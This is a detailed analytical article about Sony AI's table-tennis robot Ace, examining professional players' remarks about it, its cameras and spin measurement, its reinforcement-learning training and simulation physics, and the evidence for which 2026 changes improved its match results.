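Sony AI suggests that heavy spin may be a hallmark of stronger players, in which case Ace could improve by producing more of it. This is plausible, but the difference between the two groups of human players could have other causes. The 2026 matches contained 892 points, probably more than twice as many as the April matches, and a larger sample tends to include more extreme shots. Ace also played with more spin in 2026, which gave its opponents more spin to reuse. The chart combines all eight professionals, so it does not show whether the players who beat Ace used more spin than those who lost.

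Sony AI reports that in December 2025 and March 2026 Ace hit faster shots than before, placed them more aggressively near the edge of the table and played faster rallies. Live Science mistakenly describes the robot as moving closer to the table edge. A shot near the edge is harder to reach but more likely to miss, so Ace was probably taking more risks than in April 2025. The description of Ace as winning by patience may therefore fit the matches in the *Nature* study better than the later ones. Sony AI has not published rally lengths or a comparison of winning shots for 2026.

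### Hitting early after the bounce

A player can stand close to the table and hit the ball as it rises after the bounce, or move back and hit it later. Ace tends to hit earlier than people do, even when it would do better to move back. Dürr told Sony AI that this habit "just emerged" from the robot's training and that the team does not particularly like it.

He is concerned that hitting early may narrow the range of shots. A player who waits has more time for a long swing and can lift the ball with heavy topspin from behind the table. TechRadar's *'It totally blew my mind'* also notes that stepping back and waiting sometimes allows a more strategic return. The team expects the robot to learn more humanlike timing as it explores more options in training.

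Hitting early may have won Ace points as well as lost them, because it gets the ball back to the opponent sooner. The league players whom Mukai and colleagues timed hit the ball about once a second in match rallies. If Ace met the ball a tenth of a second earlier than a person would, its opponent would have about a tenth less time between shots.

For the 2026 matches, the team added a training reward that encouraged Ace to move into position early and leave itself enough time after the bounce. Sony AI has not said how much later Ace now hits the ball. Miu Hirano, who played Ace in April 2026, said that it moved quickly, stopped and only then hit the ball, which fits the intended change.

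The shot that most impressed the former Olympian Kinjiro Nakamura seems to have come from the same habit. According to GB News, he saw Ace meet a ball early and put backspin on it in a way he had not thought possible. "No one else would have been able to do that," he said, but after seeing it he concluded that a person might be able to play the shot too.

O'Brien reports that Nakamura made these remarks to the researchers and that they appeared in the *Nature* paper. GB News credits them to *The Times*, but the wording is the same, so *The Times* may have taken them from *Nature*. GB News also writes that "human experts" had considered the shot physically impossible, though it names only Nakamura. Walia writes that he faced the robot, but O'Brien says that he watched it.

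Nakamura has seen a great deal of high-level table tennis, so his remarks are good evidence that the shot was unusual. They are not evidence that only a robot could play it, and he did not think so. They also suggest that early hitting does not limit Ace in every respect. Ace learned mainly in simulation, so it was not bound by the habits of human players and could find a shot they had overlooked.

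### Balls that clip the net

If a ball clips the net during a rally and still lands on the other side, play continues, whereas an otherwise good serve that clips the net is retaken. The net can change the ball's speed, direction and spin after the receiver has begun to move. The end of the table is only 1.37 metres from the net, and a ball travelling at 5 metres per second covers that distance in about 0.27 seconds, barely more than the 0.23 seconds an elite player needs to respond.

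In a film from the *Nature* study, which AIhub reproduces, an opponent's shot catches the net and changes direction, and Ace alters its swing in time to return it. According to Walia, Ace went on to win the point. The robot probably does not have to recognise a net ball as a special case, because it continually updates its swing from measurements of the ball's flight and spin, including those taken after the ball hits the net.

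Sony AI presents this as evidence that Ace can handle rare situations that are hard to simulate. The film supports that, but it shows only one rally, and the team had good reason to choose a successful one. Sony AI has not said how many net balls Ace faced or how many it returned. TechRadar suggests that a person might not have adjusted as quickly. That may be true of this ball, but skilled players return some net balls too, and a fair comparison would need return rates for both Ace and human players.

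### What Taira and Hirano found difficult

According to Dunham, Mayuka Taira said Ace's strengths were that "it is very hard to predict, and it shows no emotion". She could not read its reactions, so she could not sense which shots it disliked or struggled with.

The measurements support her first point. Ace's winning shots were about as fast as its others, so opponents could not watch for a sudden increase in power. Ace is also designed to vary its play. It picks from a set of skills for each shot, which Sony AI says makes it hard to predict.

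In Sony AI's June 2026 post, Hirano said Ace could handle both her spin and her hard shots, and seemed to be waiting wherever she aimed. Because it stopped before hitting, she found it hard to predict where the ball would go. She compared this to the strongest human players, who she said look less busy than others because they get into position early.

She also missed the psychological side of the game. When she is ahead against a person, she attacks more because the opponent may be discouraged. When she is behind, she knows that the opponent is eager to win and may become flustered if she keeps to her usual game. Neither idea helped her against Ace, which she said "just resets" even when it makes a mistake.

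Ace's record in close games in 2026 shows no benefit from its immunity to pressure. It won four of the ten games decided by one or two points, and two of the five matches that went to a third game. These numbers are small, and close games tend to come against stronger opponents. Ace's blankness may help it more by depriving opponents of information, which was Taira's complaint.

Hirano said that in a steady rally, where neither side attacks hard, the robot "doesn't make any mistakes at all". She still won 19 of the 63 points they played. The return rate from April 2025 covers much more than steady rallies and comes from an earlier version of the robot, so it is compatible with her remark. Both indicate that Ace is difficult to outlast.

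Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. She thought a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. She knows how the best women play, and Ace had won all its matches against her and Miyuu Kihara. Her estimate for men is harder to defend, because Daito Ono, ranked 357th, had not lost a game to the robot.

Her explanation is better supported than the figure she gave. In April 2025, people scored against Ace mostly with fast topspin and hit their winning shots harder than usual. In 2026, the professionals could still produce more spin than the robot. But power cannot be the whole explanation, because the higher-ranked Shunsuke Okano lost heavily. Sony AI has not published each player's shot speeds and spins, which would allow a direct test of her explanation.

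### How far to trust the remarks

Sony AI gathered or supplied almost all of these comments. It asked Hirano for her impressions and published some of them, and it passed Taira's and Takenaka's comments to Reuters. Nakamura spoke to the researchers. The players were also guests who had volunteered their time, so they may have been polite. Sony AI counted more than 1,800 articles about Ace in over 30 countries, so a few comments from one source could reach a large audience.

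Taira and Hirano both lost to Ace. Seven professionals have won at least one match against it, but neither Sony AI's June post nor Dunham's article quotes any of them. Sony AI says it chose Hirano because she had the highest career ranking. That is a reasonable basis for an interview but a poor way to learn about the robot's weaknesses, and Ono could probably say more than Hirano about how to beat it.

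However, Takenaka described a simple serve that worked against Ace, and Hirano said that stronger men could beat it. Sony AI had little to gain by inventing or exaggerating these unflattering comments, so they deserve more trust than general praise. Dürr told Dunham that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and that the team is working on this.

The measurements also come from Sony AI, whose partner Victas helped to collect and analyse the project's data. Peer reviewers assessed the April 2025 measurements, but the 2026 chart appeared only in a company blog post. It is still useful when players' remarks agree with the measurements, because Taira and Takenaka were describing what they experienced at the table rather than interpreting a chart. The agreement would be stronger evidence if journalists had interviewed the players independently, especially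 those who won.

### Ace as a training partner

Hirano said she had never seen adult players use table tennis machines, because the machines were on a completely different level from people. She thought Ace was good enough for even top players to practise with, and that some would probably want to use it if their training centres had one. Techlicious suggests adjusting a robot like Ace to target a player's weakness, such as a poor backhand or difficulty with heavy topspin.

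The 2026 version already has some of the controls that this would require. During a match, software sets the robot's aim (left, middle or right) and either specifies topspin or backspin or leaves the spin to the robot. A coach could in principle make the same choices, for example by asking for repeated backspin to one side. The robot would not tire, and its consistency would suit long drills.

Ace would be less useful for other parts of the game, because it gives players no practice at reading a human opponent's body and cannot produce the heaviest spin that professionals face. If it still hits unusually early, a player who trained with it too often might get used to the wrong timing.

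Cost and space are also obstacles. Ace needs a custom-built arm, a dozen camera units and a suitable court, and SlashGear describes it as mainly a test bed for AI development rather than something people will soon be able to buy.

Sony AI has not published any test of whether practice with Ace makes people better at table tennis. Several of Ace's 2026 opponents did better after their first match, but they may only have been learning to play against the robot. A proper test would have similar players train for the same number of hours with either Ace or a human partner, then compare their results in matches against other people.

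## How Ace works and what was changed between the series

A shot often takes less than a quarter of a second to reach the other player, according to Mukai and colleagues. In that time, Ace has to locate the ball, measure its spin and bring the racket to the right place at the right angle. Sony AI puts the total latency of the cameras, software and motors at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite human player. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second covers about 40 centimetres in 20.2 milliseconds.

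The 20.2 milliseconds are only the delay before the arm starts to respond. The swing takes much longer, so the short delay helps mostly by letting Ace correct a swing already under way.

### Locating the ball and measuring its spin

Nine cameras around the court each take 200 pictures a second. Software finds the ball in each picture by its colour and shape, then combines the views to calculate its position in three dimensions. *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy as about 3 millimetres within a space 14 metres long, 7 metres wide and 5 metres high.

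These cameras can't measure heavy spin because the ball covers only a few pixels in their wide view and turns too far between frames. At 150 turns per second, it makes three-quarters of a turn between frames, which looks the same as a quarter-turn in the opposite direction.

Ace therefore has three more camera units to measure spin. Each contains an event camera, whose pixels send a signal only when the brightness changes. A telephoto lens magnifies the ball, but its view is 1.8 degrees wide, or about 9 centimetres at 3 metres away. Two small motorised mirrors keep the ball in view, and a liquid lens that adjusts within about 3 milliseconds keeps it in focus.

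Because the mirrors follow the ball's flight, most of the remaining changes in brightness come from the printed logo turning with the ball. A neural network uses 15 milliseconds of these signals to estimate the spin's speed and axis, along with the estimate's uncertainty. A second program then tests many spin speeds around the same axis. For each speed, it rotates the signals back to a single moment, then keeps the speed that gives the sharpest image of the logo. The system produces 750 estimates a second with a delay of 3 milliseconds.

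Hu and colleagues checked these estimates against a slower, more accurate method run on recordings. On average, the two differed by 6.4 degrees in spin axis and 8.8 per cent in spin speed, or about 40 radians per second for a ball spinning at 450. These averages cover only the half of the estimates with the lowest uncertainty, so the error across all estimates is presumably larger. The error also grows with spin, partly because the network was trained on few examples of very fast spin, so Ace has difficulty measuring the heaviest spins as well as producing them.

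An opponent's shot rarely hides the logo for long. In seven elite matches, the logo was out of sight for more than half of the ball's flight in only 2.2 per cent of 2,642 flights, or about eight per match. The three units also view the ball from different directions, and the software uses the least uncertain of their estimates.

Torrente and colleagues write that the camera system can track the opponent's body and racket in real time, as well as the ball. The team also used it to record people's one-armed tosses as models for Ace's serve. Sony AI's accounts don't show whether Ace uses data on the opponent's movements during a rally.

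### From measurement to stroke

For each shot, one layer of software picks a skill, such as topspin to the left. The policy, a trained neural network, then turns that skill and the latest measurements into joint movements. Peter Stone distinguishes skill from tactics within a rally and strategy over a match, and says that most of the learning in the *Nature* version went into skill.

Google DeepMind's robot chose its skills partly by what had worked against the current opponent. Sony AI does not say that Ace does this. If Ace does not, it could keep playing to an opponent's strengths after a human player would have stopped.

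A control computer sends new target positions to the motors every millisecond, but the arm lags slightly behind them. In a test by Mukai and colleagues, the racket was up to 12.8 centimetres behind its target when it was moving at 22 metres per second. Dividing the distance by the speed gives a delay of 5.8 milliseconds. The team built this delay into the simulation, so the policy learned to allow for it.

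The arm has eight joints because Mukai and colleagues counted eight things that the robot has to control in a competitive shot: three for the position of the racket, two for its angle, and three for the direction and speed of the shot. Three of the rotating joints turn about parallel axes, so their speeds add up at the racket. Between shots, the racket points away from the table, which leaves the arm free to swing quickly to either side. The arm is symmetrical, so the team could mirror each training example and use it twice.

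Mukai and colleagues wanted the simulated racket to match the real one to within 0.4 centimetres and 0.003 radians, or about 0.17 degrees. They calculated that an angle error of this size would move the landing point by 10 centimetres in a shot from 2 metres behind the net. Their model of the joints met both targets, with average errors of 0.056 centimetres and 0.0009 radians.

However, Mukai and colleagues calculated these errors from sensors in the motors, which cannot detect bending in the arm. In *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that bending, calibration errors and manufacturing tolerances can put the racket off by around 8 millimetres and 0.7 degrees. By Mukai and colleagues' method, an error of 0.7 degrees would move the landing point by about 40 centimetres or more. The real racket therefore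 probably misses the accuracy target on some shots, even though the model met it.

### Training with a better-informed critic

Dürr told Fortune's *Meet Ace the paddle wielding robot who just beat humans* (2026) that nobody could program a robot by hand to play table tennis. Ace learned its strokes by reinforcement learning, using two neural networks. The policy produces movements, and the critic estimates how much reward each movement will lead to. In the usual form of this method, the critic estimates

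*Q*(*s*, *a*) = the expected value of *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *s* is the state of the ball and the robot, *a* is the movement, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. *γ*, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Training adjusts the policy towards movements with a higher *Q*.

Ace's training used a privileged critic. In the simulation, the critic received the true state *s*, including the ball's exact position and spin, while the policy received only *o*, noisy and delayed measurements like those from real cameras. Training adjusted the policy *π* to raise *Q*(*s*, *π*(*o*)), the critic's rating of the movement the policy chose from *o*.

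Giving the critic the true state makes its ratings more reliable, because a critic with noisy data would often misjudge where the ball was and rate good movements as bad. The policy has to find movements that work well for all the ball states that could have produced its measurements, and it does better when it combines several measurements than when it relies on the latest one. It therefore learned to merge data from the different sensors and anticipate the ball's path without explicit instructions. The critic is used only in training, so Ace does not need the true state during a match.

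Sony AI had used a version of the method in GT Sophy, its agent for the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Dürr told Sony AI that he had at first doubted the privileged-critic approach would work on a physical robot, but the results convinced him.

Accounts of the simulated training differ. Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, says that the robot plays against itself, and eWeek's *Sony’s Ping-Pong Robot ‘Ace’ Is Beating Elite Human Players* reports 3,000 hours of such play before Ace touched a real paddle. But Sony AI's more technical accounts describe training on a collection of incoming shots. In *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot*, Bi, Conti and colleagues (2026) trained a similar policy entirely on single shots. Ace's policy probably also learned mostly by returning individual balls rather than by playing whole matches. The claim about the paddle is also misleading, since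 Sony AI developed Ace over five years of work with real equipment, starting with juggling a ball.

As far as Sony AI's accounts show, the policy does not change during a match. Ace learns from an opponent only when the team adds the recorded shots to the simulation and retrains the policy, whereas the opponent can adjust after every point.

### Changes to the policy and the cameras

For the 2026 matches, the team roughly doubled the policy to about 4.5 million weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and made the critic about eight times larger, at about 51.5 million. A large critic slows only training, while the policy has to produce movements in real time. Sony AI says the larger networks earned substantially more reward in training, but this result comes from simulation and does not show how many more points they won on the court.

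In April 2025, Ace switched between several networks to vary its shots. In 2026, it used a single network with nine skills, one for each combination of three targets and three spin settings. The team fed the chosen skill into several layers of the network during training. Because the skills share one network, any improvement in training should benefit all nine.

The policy also practised against the faster shots that the team had collected in earlier matches. These gave Ace less time to react, so the team added a reward for getting into position early. Sony AI describes it in words that amount to

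reward ∝ *D* × Δ*t* / Δ*x*,

where *D* is the arm's dexterity when it hits the ball, Δ*t* is the time between the bounce and the hit, and Δ*x* is how far the robot's base moves in that time. The policy earns more if the base has done most of its travelling before the bounce, and if it leaves enough time afterwards for a good swing. The second part also works against Ace's habit of hitting too early.

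The team also cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues give 7.5 milliseconds for the same kind of camera system, possibly because they timed a slightly different part of the process. The 1.5-millisecond saving is useful but small. It would reduce the total latency of 20.2 milliseconds by about 7 per cent, and a ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 3 centimetres in 1.5 milliseconds.

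### A more accurate simulation

A policy trained in simulation will make mistakes on a real court wherever the simulated ball behaves differently from a real one. Conti and colleagues calculate the ball's flight from

*m***a** = −½*cρA*|**v**|**v** − *kρV*(**v** × **ω**) + *m***g**,

where *m* is the ball's mass, **a** its acceleration, **v** its velocity and **ω** its spin. *A* and *V* are the ball's cross-section and volume, and *ρ* is the density of the air. The first term is drag. The second is the Magnus force, which makes a spinning ball curve, and the third is gravity.

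In simpler models, the drag coefficient *c* and the Magnus coefficient *k* are constants. Conti and colleagues found that both vary with speed and spin. Their value for *c* is 0.55 at 2.5 metres per second. At 17.5 metres per second, it is 0.47 for a ball with little spin and 0.37 for one spinning at about 735 radians per second. At that higher speed, a model with *c* fixed at 0.55 would overestimate the drag by 17 per cent for the ball with little spin and by almost 50 per cent for the other.

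This fits a fault that Dürr described to Sony AI. As players hit harder smashes, the team noticed that the simulated ball came down sooner than the real one. In the *Nature* version, the Magnus coefficient already changed with speed, but apparently the drag coefficient did not.

Conti and colleagues compared the new models with those from the *Nature* study, using recordings from 277 games. The median error in the ball's flight path fell from 9.7 to 8.1 millimetres. A neural network now corrects the physical model of racket contact, and median errors in the ball's speed and spin after contact fell by roughly half. The team had fitted the *Nature* models to different data, and perhaps to slightly different hardware, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvements.

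The paper's most prominent result is a 59 per cent reduction in the median error of the predicted landing point, from 37 to 15 centimetres. The baseline was a model from 2011, not the *Nature* version, so the reduction does not measure progress between the series. A quarter of the new predictions still missed by more than about 25 centimetres, mostly because of errors in the racket model. Ace does not control which part of the racket meets the ball, and hits far from the centre are hard to predict.

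### A new search for serves

The team calculates each of Ace's serves in advance instead of using the rally policy, and the robot repeats the motion without adjusting it to the toss. This is risky because tosses vary, and after 0.7 seconds the ball can be about a centimetre from its expected position in any direction.

For the April 2025 matches, the team simulated every serve with a single average toss. From November 2025, it tested each candidate serve on many recorded tosses, which favoured serves that still worked when the toss varied. Ace also began to serve from both sides of its body.

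In December, the team replaced the genetic algorithm it used to search for serves with Bayesian optimisation. The genetic algorithm kept the best serves from each round and altered them at random. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of which settings are likely to work and uses it to choose what to try next. Both methods need a score for every attempt. Illegal serves lose fewer points the closer they come to being legal, while legal ones earn points for qualities such as heavy spin or a low flight over the net.

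Torrente and colleagues ran each method 200 times. The new method's average score was 15 per cent higher than the genetic algorithm's, and it failed to find any legal serve in 4 runs, compared with 11 for the genetic algorithm. In a separate test, the robot tried 100 serves that had worked in simulation, and 54 worked in reality. Unusual tosses, calibration errors and inaccurate physics contributed about equally to the failures. Skilled players then judged which of the working serves were hard enough to use in matches.

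The team allowed faster and more abrupt serving motions from February 2026. In March, it gave priority to sidespin and topspin.

### Lighter parts and stronger motors

The engineers used topology optimisation to make the robot lighter. In this method, a computer removes material that a part doesn't need to be stiff enough. The shapes are often too complex for ordinary machining, so the team 3D-printed them in metal. The *Nature* version already had two such parts in the arm. For the 2026 matches, the team redesigned two parts of the base, reducing their combined weight from 12.4 to 8.3 kilograms.

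It also fitted motors one size larger to the first two rotating joints. A larger motor is stronger but heavier, so Mukai and colleagues used a computer model to compare designs before building one. They measured the spare torque, or turning force, in each part as

spare torque = (1 − |*τ*| / *τ*ₘₐₓ) × 100%,

where *τ* is the torque that a movement needs and *τ*ₘₐₓ is the most that the part can deliver or withstand. They calculated the lowest spare torque for each part, using arm movements recorded in games against elite players.

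| Part | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Second joint, motor | 5.65% | 53.53% |
| Second joint, gearbox | 38.45% | 41.44% |
| Third joint, motor | 6.49% | 11.31% |
| Fourth joint, gearbox | 5.88% | 13.48% |

At the most demanding moment of the movement, the original motor in the second joint had to deliver 94.35 per cent of its maximum torque. The larger motor needs only 46.47 per cent of its maximum for the same movement, so its maximum torque is about twice as high relative to the load. This does not make the arm twice as fast, because the second joint's gearbox is now closer to its limit than the motor is, and other joints are much closer to theirs.

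The revised design also differed slightly from the robot that the team built. It included lighter plastic gears in the sixth joint, near the racket, which the team rejected because they might wear out. Larger motors near the base of the arm do not reduce the load on joints further along it, so the predicted gains in the third and fourth joints must have come from the plastic gears. The real robot therefore probably still has only about 6 per cent to spare in those joints.

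The gain in the second joint is more certain, because measurements from a match before the upgrade and a match after it also show a clear increase in that motor's spare torque. Sony AI says the hardware changes let the joint accelerate much faster, and that Ace could then play more aggressive shots with more spin.

### Which changes made the difference

Sony AI says it could improve Ace "mostly through retraining rather than redesigning". This may be true of the work involved, but the match results can't show whether the training or the new hardware contributed more, because the 2026 robot had all the changes at once and Sony AI has not reported any match in which it removed one of them.

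Only the changes to the serve have dates. Torrente and colleagues list them for six sessions, along with the points Ace won directly from its serves. The last two columns of the next table are estimates calculated from their figures.

| Session | Change to the serves | Direct points | Points won on Ace's serve | Points won on opponent's serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original method | 20 of 177 (11%) | 48% | 52% |
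| November 2025 | Varied tosses, both sides | 9 of 102 (9%) | 56% | 56% |
| December 2025 | New search method | 14 of 171 (8%) | 56% | 48% |
| February 2026 | Faster motions allowed | 2 of 125 (2%) | 55% | 50% |
| March 2026 | More sidespin and topspin, weak serves replaced | 23 of 109 (21%) | 61% | 60% |
| April 2026 | Weak serves replaced | 8 of 40 (20%) | 65% | 73% |

The estimates are needed because each row of results in Torrente and colleagues combines all the sessions up to that date. Their range of 51.5 to 58.7 per cent for Ace's chance of winning a point on its own serve in April 2026 therefore covers the whole year, not just the matches against Miu Hirano. Subtracting each cumulative total from the next gives the result for a single session. The last column assumes that Ace received about as many serves as it hit. The estimates fit the published scores, since Ace won 70 per cent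 of all its points against Hirano.

Torrente and colleagues conclude that Ace became more likely to win points on its own serve but not on its opponent's. The session estimates support this only in part. From November 2025 onwards, Ace won about 57 per cent of the points on its own serve, up from 48 per cent in April 2025, and about 54 per cent on its opponents' serves, up from 52. The gain was larger on its own serve, as one would expect from better serves, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

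The cumulative figures also hide a rise in March and April 2026, when Ace did much better on its opponents' serves too. A better serve would not explain that improvement, so either Ace had improved in rallies and at returning serves, or these opponents happened to suit it.

The February session suggests that faster and spinnier serves are not enough to win points directly. Ace's serves then had more spin than those of the professionals it played, but only two of 125 won a point directly. A month later, after the team had changed the selection of serves, about one in five did. The increase is far too large to be luck, but the new selection may not explain all of it, because the opponents had also changed, from two elite men and Maki Shiomi to three other professionals.

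For April 2025, Torrente and colleagues list six elite players and 20 direct points, while the *Nature* study lists five elite players and 16 direct points, counting only those against the elite players. The other four points presumably came against the two professionals or the sixth elite player.

Bi and colleagues tested a neural network that predicts the ball's flight from real recordings. They replayed identical shots to two versions of a robot, so changes of opponent could not affect the comparison. Both versions used the same policy and differed only in the source of its predictions. The policy returned 81 of 200 shots by professionals with a simple physics model and 117 with the new network. For 200 shots by university players, the number rose from 80 to 146.

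Bi and colleagues do not say that Ace used this network in its matches, and their physics model was cruder than the one Conti and colleagues developed for Ace. But Sony AI could run the same kind of test on the changes made for 2026, by adding them one at a time to the April 2025 version and replaying the same professional shots. This would measure how many more balls Ace returned, but not how many more points it won.

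Even then, the separate gains might not add up to the total. Sony AI describes a cycle in which better cameras produced cleaner data, which improved the simulation, and a stronger robot drew harder shots from its opponents, which gave the team more data on fast balls. Some changes also depended on others. The team needed the reward for moving early because it had added faster shots to the training, so the reward might have achieved little without those shots.
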